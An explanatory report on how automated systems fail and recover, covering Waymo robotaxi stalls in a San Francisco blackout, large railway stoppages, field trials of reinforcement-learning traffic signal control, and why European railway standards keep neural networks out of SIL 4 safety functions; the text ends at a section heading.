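Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm a decision, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed.

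Such a backlog can appear suddenly. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute. If 30 arrive each minute, cars rarely wait long, but if 60 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request will wait five minutes to be answered. A procedure can therefore work well in small outages, as Waymo says this one had, but fail in a large one.

Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages during the outage, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Each lasted at least two minutes, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Some cars must have stopped more than once, because Waymo's fleet in the whole Bay Area was just over 800, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, therefore probably misread the figure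 when it described more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

Dark signals and ordinary traffic had already caused jams, and some of the Waymo cars may have been stuck in them. The number of stoppages therefore doesn't measure how much of the congestion the robotaxis caused. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to move them in a particular order, which would be difficult if they handled each car separately.

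### When stopping is dangerous

A stopped train can become dangerous if passengers have to stay on it. After the British shutdown, the trains relied on batteries, with emergency lighting and only fans for ventilation, according to RAIL's *Software prevented GTR Desiro City's from being reset during National Grid power*. On a hot day, passengers in a full carriage could become ill long before a technician arrived.

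Passengers who leave a train face other dangers. In Spain, most people on conventional lines got out by themselves, according to Adif, while most on high-speed lines had to wait for rescue. Ara's *Thousands of passengers trapped and evacuated from trains* describes people walking along dark tracks by the light of their phones. Staff cannot safely let nearby trains move until they know everyone is off the track, so passengers who give up waiting can prolong the stoppage.

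Very large evacuations can also go well. Gacetín Madrid reports that 230 metro trains were running in Madrid when the power failed and that 44 of them stopped in tunnels. About 150,000 people left the network safely through tunnels and stations.

Although the usual advice is to stop, a train on fire in a tunnel should generally continue to a station or into the open air if it can still move, because stopping in the tunnel would leave its passengers in the smoke. An automatic system that stopped the train for any serious fault could make this emergency worse.

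On roads, a stopped vehicle may harm people who are far from it. SFCTA reports that during the San Francisco power outage, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was keeping a fire engine from an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m.

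Firefighters can ask Waymo to move a stalled car remotely, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that, according to a senior fire officer, they could not always get through by phone. The article also gives Waymo's count of 62 cars that the company's own crews or tow trucks had to retrieve. Stopping may have been the safest choice for each car and its passengers, but that does not take into account people waiting for an ambulance.

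### Limiting the spread

The easiest remedy in Britain was to let trains restart once the supply frequency recovered. Siemens's original design stopped the converter below 49 Hz and restarted it above 49.5 Hz, a gap meant to keep it from repeatedly switching on and off. After the incident, Siemens agreed that a brief drop in frequency should not require a technician. The Office of Rail and Road called for a software patch and a check of every other condition that triggered a permanent shutdown.

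Introducing software gradually also helps limit how far failures spread. Siemens was still updating the trains in August 2019, and drivers could restart those with the older version. If it had finished, every train that shut down would have needed a technician. But a gradual introduction also leaves known faults in some trains for longer.

A backup is useful only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the main system and something triggers the switch to it. The German radio system would switch to its twin only if it received a fault message. It might be safer for the main system to keep sending confirmations that it is working, and for the twin to take over when they stop. Track circuits work on the same principle, though this arrangement would not catch a faulty system that kept sending confirmations. Deutsche Bahn has since limited maintenance to between midnight and 4 a.m., and to whichever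 system is not in use.

Railways need equipment that works without the grid during a long blackout. Adif's lessons include the need for independent communications, longer-running generators and more staff on trains. Trains with large enough batteries could also crawl to the next station, which would have helped the 44 that stopped in Madrid's tunnels.

On the roads, signals can hold traffic outside a congested area, and vehicles can pull over where they won't block the junction. Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should reduce requests for help, but it also removes some human checks on the cars' decisions.

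Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) also quotes Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who wants companies to prove that their cars could handle an earthquake. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026), Waymo cars were again involved in gridlock on 4 July 2026, and Lurie asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies.

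### How large could a stoppage become?

The time needed to repair the original fault is a poor guide to how long the disruption will last.

| Event | Original fault | Recovery | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2019 | Frequency below 49 Hz for 33 seconds | Full service within 24 hours | Office of Rail and Road |
| Northern Germany, 2022 | Radio out for nearly 3 hours | Some disruption afterwards | MooseJawToday |
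| Spain, 2025 | Power out for up to 16 hours | High-speed timetable normal by noon the next day, some faults until 5 May | heise online, Adif |
| San Francisco, 2025 | Power out until the next midday for most customers | Waymo service resumed after a day | Jacobs, Cyprus Mail |
| Germany, 2026 | Radio out for about 2 hours | Disruption expected into the next morning | Rhein-Zeitung, Rahn and colleagues |

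In these cases, most service returned within about a day. The area affected depended on how widely the failed equipment, power supply or software was shared. In Germany in 2026, the failure affected almost the whole national network, which has 33,400 km of line and an average of 50,000 trains a day. Alstom's software fault affected more than one country, so a failure can spread beyond a single national network.

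The German radio failed late in the evening, when relatively few trains are usually running. The same two-hour failure during a weekday rush hour would have trapped or delayed far more people and left more trains and crews out of place. A blackout longer than Spain's could exhaust the batteries and generators that kept its control centres working.

The accounts from Adif, the Office of Rail and Road and Poland's audit office record no train collisions in these stoppages. This is good evidence that railways can stop on a very large scale without trains colliding. It does not rule out deaths from delayed ambulances or untreated illness, which railway records would probably not include.

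It also applies only to faults that make trains stop. The defect behind the Fort Totten collision instead kept a track circuit from detecting a train. The Washington Metro later found the same defect in dozens of other track circuits. A shared fault of this kind could endanger trains in many places while service appeared normal.

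## Why has reinforcement learning for traffic signals seen so little street use?

Reinforcement learning (RL) has controlled real traffic signals, but the documented cases are trials covering a few junctions at a time. In simulation, learned controllers often cut delay by more than 10 per cent, but much of that advantage can disappear when traffic differs from what they were trained on. When a trial in Cambridge compared a learned controller with a recently recalibrated conventional system, car journeys took about the same time under both. A city that already runs SCOOT, SCATS or another adaptive system therefore has limited reason to switch to a learned controller, especially since engineers can't read its procedure as they can read the existing rules.

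### What the controller learns

An RL controller repeatedly observes the junction, chooses an action and receives a numerical score. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, define the three parts for one simulated four-way junction:

- **State:** the number of vehicles in each approach lane, and how long each current green has lasted.
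- **Action:** the next pair of compatible movements to get green, out of eight possible pairs.
- **Reward:** the total delay of all approaching vehicles, divided by 300 seconds and given a minus sign. Ten vehicles delayed by 30 seconds each would give a reward of −1.

A policy is the procedure that turns a state into an action. Here it is a neural network that gives each of the eight pairs a probability. Before a pair is chosen, the software rules out any that would end a green before its minimum time or cut short the yellow and all-red periods.

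Training begins in a traffic simulator, where an untrained network runs the junction badly for an hour of simulated time while a second network estimates how much delay to expect from each state. The training software then adjusts the first network, making actions more likely in similar states if they led to less delay than expected, and less likely if they led to more. It limits the size of each adjustment, then runs more simulated hours.

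The faster to learn of the team's two controllers stopped improving within about 500 simulated hours. The same training on a real street would have meant up to three weeks of poor signal timings, which is one reason researchers train in simulation.

The controller also has to consider delay that comes later. Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022), in *The Real Deal*, a review of the obstacles to street use, give the usual formula for the value of taking action a in state s:

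Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the next action. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Suppose γ is 0.99. Keeping the main road green brings a reward of −10 and leads to a state worth −50, while switching to the side road brings −14 and leads to a state worth −40. Keeping the main road green is then worth −59.5 and switching is worth −53.6, so switching is better even though it causes more delay at first.

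### Max-pressure, a rule that needs no training

Max-pressure control chooses the next green by a much simpler rule. For each movement, it subtracts the queue on the road the cars will enter from the queue waiting at the signal. It then gives the green to the set of compatible movements with the largest total.

| Movement | Cars upstream | Cars downstream | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastbound | 12 | 10 | 2 |
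| Westbound | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Northbound | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Southbound | 4 | 2 | 2 |

In this example, the east–west movements have a total pressure of 5 and the north–south movements have 8, so north–south gets the green. A rule that served the longest queues would have given the green to east–west, where 20 cars are waiting, compared with 11 on north–south. But those cars would have moved into streets that were already filling up, which is how a queue at one junction blocks the next.

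An engineer can check any of these decisions by hand. But the rule requires data on the downstream queues, and in its basic form it can leave a single car waiting for as long as the other streets have higher pressure.

RL researchers also borrow from max-pressure. *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes MPLight, a learned controller that uses pressure as both its input and its reward. Max-pressure is therefore a fair baseline for measuring what training adds. If a learned controller cannot beat it, a city could do at least as well with max-pressure, which is a single line of arithmetic.

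### When the traffic changes

Kwesiga and colleagues compared RL with vehicle-actuated signals whose timings they had optimised for each test, a stronger baseline than an old fixed plan. On the traffic used in training, RL cut average delay by 11 to 32 per cent, depending on the movement.

They then changed where the traffic came from and where it went. A controller trained on a single traffic pattern did worse than the actuated signals on two eastbound movements, including the left turn. A controller trained on three patterns did better than the actuated signals on most movements. The exceptions included two left turns made by only 60 vehicles an hour. The reward counts total delay, so the controller can improve its score by neglecting a movement that few drivers use.

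The improvement from varied training may be smaller than it looks, because the second controller faced an easier test. On the team's scale, where 0 means identical traffic and 1 means completely different, the hardest test pattern was 0.60 away from the single training pattern but only 0.35 away from one of the other patterns that the second controller had trained on. The junction was also hypothetical, with no right turns.

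Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control*, found a similar weakness in a simulation of a five-junction road in Taoyuan, Taiwan. They trained every controller on morning peak traffic of about 4,800 vehicles an hour, then tested it on that traffic and on late-evening traffic of about 1,800. Each kind of RL controller had three versions. The first received data from one junction, the second also received data from neighbouring junctions, and the third received data from the whole road.

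| Controller | Peak travel time (seconds) | Evening travel time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 384 | 129 |
| Max-pressure | 266 | 127 |
| RL, same turning shares throughout training | 250 to 266 | 130 to 136 |
| RL, turning shares varied in training | 231 to 256 | 119 to 129 |

In the evening, all three versions trained on unvarying traffic were slower than fixed timing. Huang and colleagues explain that such a controller tends to memorise a schedule that suits its training traffic instead of responding to the vehicles it detects. In the evening, it is therefore running something close to a fixed-time plan meant for a different time of day.

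It helped to randomly vary the shares of traffic turning left, turning right or going straight. Two of the three versions then beat max-pressure in the evening, by 2 and 6 per cent, but the version using data from a single junction still did not. The simulation included only four-wheeled vehicles. Some of the authors work for ELAN Microelectronics, which helped fund the research.

Zou and colleagues tested transfer to new roads as well as new traffic. They trained five conventional RL controllers on one simulated grid of 16 junctions and then ran them on five sets of traffic data from Jinan and Hangzhou in China. Of the 25 average travel times, 24 were worse than those of max-pressure. The team also gave results for the same controllers after training on each test set:

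| Controller | Test sets where it beat max-pressure after transfer | After training on each set |
|---|---|---|
| MPLight | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| AttendLight | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| CoLight | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Efficient-CoLight | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Advanced-CoLight | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Zou and colleagues write that RL overtakes traditional methods once it trains on the test data. Their figures fully support this for only one of the five controllers. Across all five, 13 of the 25 results support it.

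The travel times after transfer and after local training also differ by a whole number of seconds in 24 of the 25 pairs, although the decimals of two separate simulations would match only about once in a hundred pairs. On the first Jinan set, for example, CoLight's times are 472.44 seconds after transfer and 272.44 after local training. For Efficient-CoLight, the difference is exactly 400 seconds in four cases out of five. At least one set of figures therefore probably does not come straight from separate runs. The general finding agrees with the other two studies, but the size of the losses is not reliable.

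The paper's own controller, Traffic-R1, is a 3-billion-parameter language model further trained for signal control. In the same comparison, without training on the test data, it achieved travel times only 1.5 to 7 per cent shorter than those under max-pressure, which is a simple rule.

### How simulation differs from the street

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a controller trained in simulation is used in real conditions. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) divided this gap into four parts and tested 18 methods of reducing it. The tests used 33 kinds of mismatch and 10 simulated road networks, with 1 to 16 signals each, based on places in the United States, Germany and China.

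| Gap | What changed after training | What the fixes achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Noisy counts, failed detectors, or detectors that covered less of the road | Helped in some cases and harmed in others |
| Action | Choices took effect late, or the signals refused changes that the rules forbid | Recovered most of the loss |
| Transition | Vehicles followed one another differently because they carried light or heavy loads, or because of rain or snow | Helped in some cases and harmed in others |
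| Reward | The city also cared about emissions, safety or fairness | Two of the three methods did worse than no fix |

Delay in carrying out the controller's choices reduced performance the most. Some real signals count down before they change, so a requested green may not start at once. The simulated controller made a choice every 10 seconds, and the delay ranged from 20 to 60 seconds. With a 60-second delay, each choice took effect six steps late, when the queues it was meant for might have cleared.

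The loss from this delay was also the easiest to reverse. The successful methods predicted what traffic would look like when the controller's choice took effect. Training under the same delay without that prediction recovered little. The successful methods worked even though they assumed a 20-second delay when the true delay was up to three times as long.

Broken detectors did less damage on average, but even the best fix for them tended to make travel times longer than no fix. On the least congested network, in Ingolstadt, fixes could also do more harm than good because there was so little lost performance to recover. An engineer therefore cannot add every available fix as a precaution, and must first take measurements on the street to find out what is wrong at a particular site.

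The "real" environment in this study was a second simulator, which let the researchers introduce one mismatch at a time, although streets can have all of them at once. The simulations left out pedestrians, and each value in the detailed comparison between networks came from a single run. The study is good evidence that known fixes are unreliable, but it cannot show how much performance a given controller would lose on an actual road.

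### What has run on streets

VivaCity, a British company that makes camera-based traffic sensors, put its RL controller on three junctions in Greater Manchester in 2020, according to *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, the company's own 2021 account in Highways News. By 2021, a single controller trained in simulation had run five junctions on a main road along the Manchester–Salford border. Chen and colleagues were therefore already out of date when they wrote in 2022 that, to their knowledge, nobody had ever deployed an RL signal controller.

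At another stage of the trials, the system's learned controller ran one public junction in Manchester in a closed loop from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., without constant human monitoring. Software alerted the company's staff if something seemed wrong.

The reviewers may have missed this work because they searched Google Scholar, while VivaCity presented its results at an industry symposium. Their claim is closer to the truth if "deployed" means permanent service, since the Manchester installations were trials. The trials were also small, covering 15 junctions in Greater Manchester over four years, according to Connecting Cambridgeshire, a public body. According to CiTTi Magazine's *Green means go*, the area's transport authority has more than 750 junctions on SCOOT and more than 250 on MOVA, a British adaptive system for single junctions.

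VivaCity's reported savings vary with the comparison:

| Setting | Compared with | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation of six junctions | Vehicle-actuated or similar control | 45 per cent less waiting |
| Early street results on key routes | Existing control | 30 per cent shorter journeys |
| One junction in Salford, 2021 | Existing control | 23 per cent shorter journeys |
| Cambridge | Recently recalibrated MOVA | Similar journey times for motor traffic |

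For Salford, VivaCity reports an average of 55 seconds over 103,525 journeys under the old system and 43 seconds over 57,660 journeys under its own. With so many journeys, chance is unlikely to explain the 12-second difference. But roadworks, weather or school holidays could still have affected one set of journeys more than the other, and the averages don't show how well the old system had been set up.

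The Cambridge trial is more informative on that last point, and VivaCity says an outside evaluator did the comparison. Elsewhere, much of the benefit could have come from replacing neglected settings, as in the older studies of adaptive signals. VivaCity's chief executive said the Cambridge system detected pedestrians and cyclists better than traditional equipment, which would make it easier to give them priority. But that benefit comes from the sensors, and a rule-based controller could use the same data.

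Traffic-R1 has run at ten junctions in the business district of an unnamed Chinese city, with more than 55,000 vehicles a day. For six weeks, the city alternated weekly between Traffic-R1 and manual control. During weekday evening peaks, the average queue fell 9.3 per cent, from 34.5 to 31.3, and the longest queue fell from 50.3 to 48.1. Daily staff time fell from more than two hours to a little over half an hour.

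Each method therefore ran for three weeks. Zou and colleagues give no margins of error, so a week of unusually light traffic could account for some of the difference. The comparison was with manual control, so it doesn't show whether max-pressure or SCATS would have done as well.

For routine traffic, Traffic-R1 writes a timing plan based on a separate learned model's forecast of the next day's traffic, and staff at the traffic authority review the plan before it goes into use. Traffic-R1 reacts in real time only to incidents, under expert supervision. Zou and colleagues say that safety and regulatory requirements make fully automatic control "infeasible in public infrastructure", although VivaCity's unmonitored trial shows that this is not true everywhere.

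The paper also acknowledges that the researchers could not study how the language model's errors might destabilise traffic on a large scale, or collect drivers' reactions. Three of the seven authors list the company PCITECH as an affiliation.

### What is learned, and who approves it?

The word "AI" covers systems that differ in which part their makers fitted to data and in whether a person approves the result.

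| System | What is learned | Who approves changes to the lights |
|---|---|---|
| SCATS, Surtrac and earlier versions of SCOOT | At most, estimates of the traffic | Nobody, within limits that engineers set |
| SCOOT 8AI | Undisclosed, perhaps a congestion forecast | Apparently nobody, as in earlier versions |
| VivaCity's trial system | Recognition of road users, and the decision procedure | Nobody, during unmonitored running |
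| Traffic-R1 | The traffic forecast and the decision procedure | Experts approve routine plans and supervise responses to incidents |

If SCOOT 8AI uses a learned forecast with the old optimiser, an engineer could still trace each signal change to a written rule, although the forecast behind it might be hard to explain. In both VivaCity's system and Traffic-R1, the rule itself is learned, but with Traffic-R1 staff can reject a bad plan before it takes effect. That protection depends on how carefully they read the plans, and they now spend much less time on the work.

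### Why cities hesitate

A simulator can give a controller the position of every vehicle. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier survey that found 67 per cent of papers on RL signals did not specify a source for their traffic data. On the street, wire loops are accurate but wear out, while cameras become less accurate in bad weather and at night. Surtrac's designers corrected for undercounts but tolerated overcounts, because these only give a queue a little extra green time. A learned controller has no such rule unless it learns one in training or its designers add one.

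Of the 160 papers in the same survey, only three included vehicles other than private ones, and only one included pedestrians. Street projects cannot leave these road users out. In China, the authorities required a pedestrian phase at peak times, so Traffic-R1's developers added one.

Better sensors can solve much of the detection problem, but the city has to buy, connect and maintain them. Many learned controllers also exchange data with neighbouring junctions, and traffic agencies report that weak radio signals lose or delay messages. VivaCity and Transport for Greater Manchester tested a private 5G network for this purpose in Salford from September 2020 to July 2022 (dates from CiTTi Magazine's *Smart Junctions 5G project cuts congestion and emissions in Manchester*). The project's final report, UKTIN (2023), says that mixing suppliers' equipment cost 75 per cent less than buying from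 one supplier, but that the benefits still depended on further work by all the suppliers.

Legal timing rules are fairly easy to build into a learned controller. Authorities set minimum green and clearance times, and U.S. states can add their own requirements. Kwesiga and colleagues blocked the controller from making illegal choices. In Sim2Signal, rules introduced only after training were among the least damaging mismatches between training and later use, and blocking illegal choices reduced the performance loss further.

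It is harder to show that the choices within those rules are sensible. Researchers can approximate a neural network with a decision tree that an auditor can read, but the tree may differ from the network in the case that matters. Traffic-R1 writes out reasons for its choices, which is more convenient but doesn't prove the choices are sensible either. In one published example, it correctly chooses the north–south green so that students can cross, but describes that signal as a pedestrian crossing, when its instructions define the signal as green for vehicles going straight ahead.

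Liability may be harder to assign when a trained network controls the signals. If a crash follows an unusual sequence of green lights under SCOOT, an investigator can look for the rule or setting that produced it and the person who chose that setting. With a trained network, the city could blame the supplier, and the supplier could blame the traffic data or the simulation. Chen and colleagues call for more work on accountability, and a cautious traffic department has a reason to wait until someone settles who is liable.

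Learned controllers are also hard to procure. A city can require a controller to obey timing limits and test that it does. It is much harder to specify how the controller should perform in traffic nobody has simulated, or to decide how much of the acceptance test to repeat after the supplier retrains it.

VivaCity says that SCOOT often loses up to 30 per cent of its performance over time and that many authorities cannot afford to recalibrate it by hand. Although the figure comes from a competitor, the underlying problem is real, since two badly set junctions cancelled out SCOOT's gains in one of its own trials. If retraining turned out to be cheaper than recalibration, learned control could be worth buying even if it performed no better than a well-tuned system. A proper comparison would cover several years and include the cost of the staff, sensors and simulation work that each option needs.

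### Does the conflict monitor settle the matter?

Supporters of learned control can reply that cities are too cautious. Whatever software chooses the signal timings, the conflict monitor still prevents conflicting greens, and the roadside controller still enforces minimum times. A bad learned optimiser would then mainly cause delay, and staff could switch back to a fixed plan.

This is a good argument for allowing limited trials, and the Manchester system ran within such limits. It is weaker as a claim that delay is the only risk. In Doha, engineers found risky crossings of opposing traffic during a legal phase. Very long reds may also frustrate drivers into taking chances, and drivers may make mistakes if the lights change in an unexpected order.

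Engineers can guard against these problems by fixing the order of the phases, capping the length of reds and setting a minimum share of green for quiet side streets. Each limit is another written rule that leaves the learned optimiser less room to save time. The limits would make the optimiser easier to accept, but it would still have to reduce delay enough to justify its cost, and the Cambridge comparison found no clear reduction for motor traffic.

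## Why are neural networks kept out of the highest-integrity railway functions?

European railway standards call for safety evidence that nobody yet knows how to produce for a neural network, though they do not ban neural networks from safety functions. With conventional software, engineers can trace each part of the program to a written requirement and measure how much of the code their tests exercised. A trained network has no written rules to trace, and showing that it is safe through testing alone would take thousands of years. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that railways do not currently use AI where they need a high safety integrity level.

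### From a hazard to an integrity level

CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, publishes the three main standards:

- *EN 50126-2:2017* (2017) covers how to assess risks and decide how reliable each safety function must be.
- *EN 50129:2026* (2026) covers the evidence that signalling electronics are safe enough.
- *EN 50716:2023* (2023) covers software, both in signalling and on trains.

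Engineers start by listing hazards, such as a train getting permission to enter occupied track. For each one, they set a tolerable hazard rate, the highest frequency the railway will accept, which they can derive from accident statistics. They divide that rate among the functions whose failure could cause the hazard, and each function's share determines its safety integrity level. If the tolerable rate is 10⁻⁸ per hour (once in a hundred million hours) and a failure of either train detection or the interlocking could cause the hazard, each might get 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

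That share falls within SIL 4, which *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* gives as a failure rate of at least 10⁻⁹ and less than 10⁻⁸ per hour for each function. SIL 3 allows ten times as many failures. The paper equates SIL 4 with one failure in 100,000 years, but that fits only the strict end of the range, and the other end is about one failure in 11,400 years.

Rates this low matter because a large railway runs many trains. If 10,000 trains each run 18 hours a day, a function that fails dangerously once in 10⁸ hours on each train will fail somewhere on the railway about every 18 months. If it fails once in 10⁹ hours, the interval is about 15 years.

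The supplier then assembles a safety case, a structured argument that the system meets its targets. EN 50129 requires a hazard log, which records each known hazard and how the engineers dealt with it, and a technical report on what happens when parts fail. It also requires the supplier to state the conditions that the railway must observe in operation and to include an independent safety assessment. A supplier can write a general safety case for a product and add a shorter one for each line that uses it.

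The software standard also separates people's roles. Whoever designs or writes the software may not verify or validate it, and at SIL 3 and 4 the validator may not report to the project manager. From SIL 1 upwards, an assessor from outside the project team judges whether the software is fit for purpose. The assessor may work for the supplier if their part of the company is organisationally independent of the project.

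### How long would testing take?

Suppose a function fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing no failure in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below λ, engineers need a test so long that a function failing at that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing it:

T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / λ

| Rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | With one unit | With 1,000 units running day and night |
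|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 years | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,000 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ | 340,000 years | 340 years |

A single dangerous failure during the test would raise the time needed to demonstrate 10⁻⁸ from about 34,000 to 54,000 years. Any change to the software also weakens the evidence, because the earlier hours were spent testing a different program.

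Railways cannot easily get this evidence from normal service either. France's driverless metros covered about 49 million km in 2024, which is about 1.6 million train-hours at an average of 30 km/h. At that rate, it would take more than 180 years to reach 3 × 10⁸ train-hours.

A simulator can run much faster than a real train, but simulated hours are evidence of safety only if dangerous situations occur in the simulation as often, and in the same forms, as on the railway. Experience with learned traffic signals has already shown how far simulation can differ from reality.

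### What conventional software relies on instead

Electronic parts fail partly at random, so engineers can estimate a failure rate for them. A software fault is systematic, meaning that the program will fail every time the same conditions occur. CENELEC therefore requires particular methods for developing and checking software at each integrity level, and the methods are the same for SIL 3 and SIL 4. "SIL 4 software" is software that engineers built and checked by these methods, without first observing it for 10⁸ hours.

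At the two highest levels, engineers must trace requirements through the design to the code, follow coding standards and test the software by running it. They normally also measure test coverage, for example by checking whether the tests tried both outcomes of every "if" in the program. Alongside the tests, they can either analyse the code without running it or use formal proof, which shows mathematically that the program obeys a stated rule.

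A simplified version of the moving limit in radio-based train control shows how proof works. Let L be the furthest point that a train may reach and R the position of the rear of the train in front. The rule is that L must never be more than R − 30 metres. Engineers show that the rule holds when the program starts and that no step in the program can break it. If the program extends L only after checking that the new value is no more than R − 30, that step is safe for every position, including those nobody would have thought to test.

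The program also has to update R. If the train in front moves forward, R rises and the rule still holds. But if that train rolls back five metres, R falls and L may be too far ahead. The proof fails at this step, so the engineers discover a case they had missed. Engineers using the B method, a formal method that has been applied to railways, write rules like this in mathematical notation and prove that each more detailed version of the design, down to the code, still obeys them.

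Such a proof cannot show that 30 metres is enough, or that the train reported its position correctly. CENELEC acknowledges that there is no known way to prove that reasonably complex safety software is free of faults, particularly faults in its specification and design. Proof removes one large class of errors, but avoiding the others still depends on people specifying the right requirements.

### What the current standards say about AI

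A table in EN 50716 rates techniques for software architecture. It rates artificial intelligence and machine learning "NR", for "positively Not Recommended", at SIL 1 to 4. It gives no recommendation for or against them at Basic Integrity, the level below SIL 1.

This rating discourages AI but does not forbid it. The table gives the same rating to dynamic reconfiguration, in which software rearranges itself while running. A supplier who uses a technique rated NR must record the reasons in the software quality assurance plan or a related document, and the assessor may accept them. The standard therefore allows a supplier to argue for a SIL 4 neural network, but the supplier would have no agreed method for justifying it.

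Europe's position has hardly changed since the previous standard, EN 50128. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) reports that EN 50128 accepted AI only at SIL 0, which is roughly equivalent to today's Basic Integrity, for purposes such as predicting faults and supporting maintenance.

In April 2026, CENELEC circulated a draft amendment, *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026), which adds guidance on AI, including generative AI, but no new technical requirements. According to the page on the draft from EVS, the Estonian standards body, the amendment is meant to clarify that the table mainly covers the design of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools. An engineer could then more confidently use AI to help draft tests for an interlocking, but a neural network inside the interlocking would still be "not recommended". Publication is planned for April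 2027.

The new edition of EN 50129, which CENELEC's members approved in April 2026, brings no obvious change. The main revisions listed in its foreword concern safety tests, tools, cybersecurity and electrical insulation.

### Which steps does a neural network break?

In an explanatory annex to EN 50716, CENELEC describes four problems that it is not yet confident anyone can solve, with either existing techniques or those now under development. They concern the training data, verification of the trained software, validation of what it has learned, and its response to small or deliberate changes in the input. These affect most of the steps in an ordinary safety argument:

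| Step | Conventional software | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Engineers write down what the software must do | Training examples stand in for part of the specification, and may leave out situations that matter |
| Traceability | Each requirement leads to identifiable code | A requirement has no identifiable place among the trained numbers |
| Coverage | Engineers can measure which branches the tests reached | Reaching every part of the network says little about which situations the tests covered |
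| Unfamiliar inputs | Engineers can write and check a rule for invalid or missing data | The network still gives an answer, which may be wrong |

Specification is probably the hardest of these. An engineer can define "occupied track" by the state of a relay, but nobody can define "a person on the track" by listing the pixel values a camera might record. Researchers can sometimes prove limits on a small network's output, but without a precise definition of a person, they have no complete rule against which to verify a network meant to recognise one.

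Small changes to an image can also change how a network classifies an object. CENELEC attributes this partly to networks learning statistical associations instead of causes. A dirty lens could therefore affect the network's output in ways the designers would struggle to predict.

The effects of later changes to a neural network are also hard to analyse. At SIL 3 and 4, engineers must analyse how each software change could affect the rest of the system. When they correct one line of an ordinary program, they can look for everything that depends on it, but retraining a network may alter millions of parameters at once, so fixing its behaviour in snow might affect its behaviour in rain.

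Much of a machine-learning system is still ordinary software. CENELEC expects the program that trains the network to meet the standard's requirements for the intended integrity level, and the computer that runs the network will also need conventional software. The difficulty is confined to the trained network, which makes the decision.

The annex also suggests why the functions with the highest integrity levels have the least to gain from machine learning, which is most useful where people cannot fully state the requirements as logical rules. Engineers already know how to write such rules for an interlocking and for most of train protection, and replacing them with a neural network would mean giving up the existing evidence.

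### Putting a monitor around the network

A learned component could propose actions, and a simpler, conventional one could reject any that are unsafe. The software standard recommends a form of this, the "safety bag", at every level from SIL 1 to SIL 4. Train protection already checks automatic driving in this way, and could do the same for a learned driving function.

This works only if the monitor can recognise danger without relying on the network. KI-LOK, a German research project, examined an AI-based system for shunting, the movement of trains around yards and sidings. Its researchers modelled the steering system in B and used a program called ProB to check the model's possible states. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) reports that they found the system safe only if the AI recognised its surroundings correctly. The formal check covered only the conventional part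 of the system and assumed that the AI's recognition was correct.

The paper then explores certified control, in which a conventional program checks evidence for the network's conclusion before the train acts on it. If the network reports a sign, for instance, the checker could test whether that part of the image has the right shape and colours. This can catch false detections, but it helps much less when the network misses something real, which is the dangerous error for an obstacle on the line, because there is then no report to check.

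### Combining sensors

Another route is to use several sensors, none of which would reach SIL 4 alone. Suppose that a camera system and a laser scanner each fail dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and that the train detects each failure within an hour. If the failures are independent, the rate at which both are out of action together is about

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ × (1 + 1) = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

That is better than the SIL 4 range, and testing each sensor to 10⁻⁵ would take only 12 days with 1,000 units. But if 1 per cent of failures have a shared cause, such as fog that blinds both sensors, the combined rate rises to about 10⁻⁷, 500 times as high.

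The rate stays below 10⁻⁸ only if fewer than one failure in 1,000 is shared. Showing this by observation, again with 95 per cent confidence, would require about 3,000 failures with none of them shared. At one failure per 100,000 hours, that would take 3 × 10⁸ hours, as long as testing the whole system directly.

Redundancy therefore solves the problem of testing time only if engineers have other reasons to believe that the sensors fail independently. Sensors that work on different physical principles help, and engineers can provoke failures in fog or darkness instead of waiting for them. Two different networks help less if both were trained on data with the same gaps.

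### Can statistics make the case?

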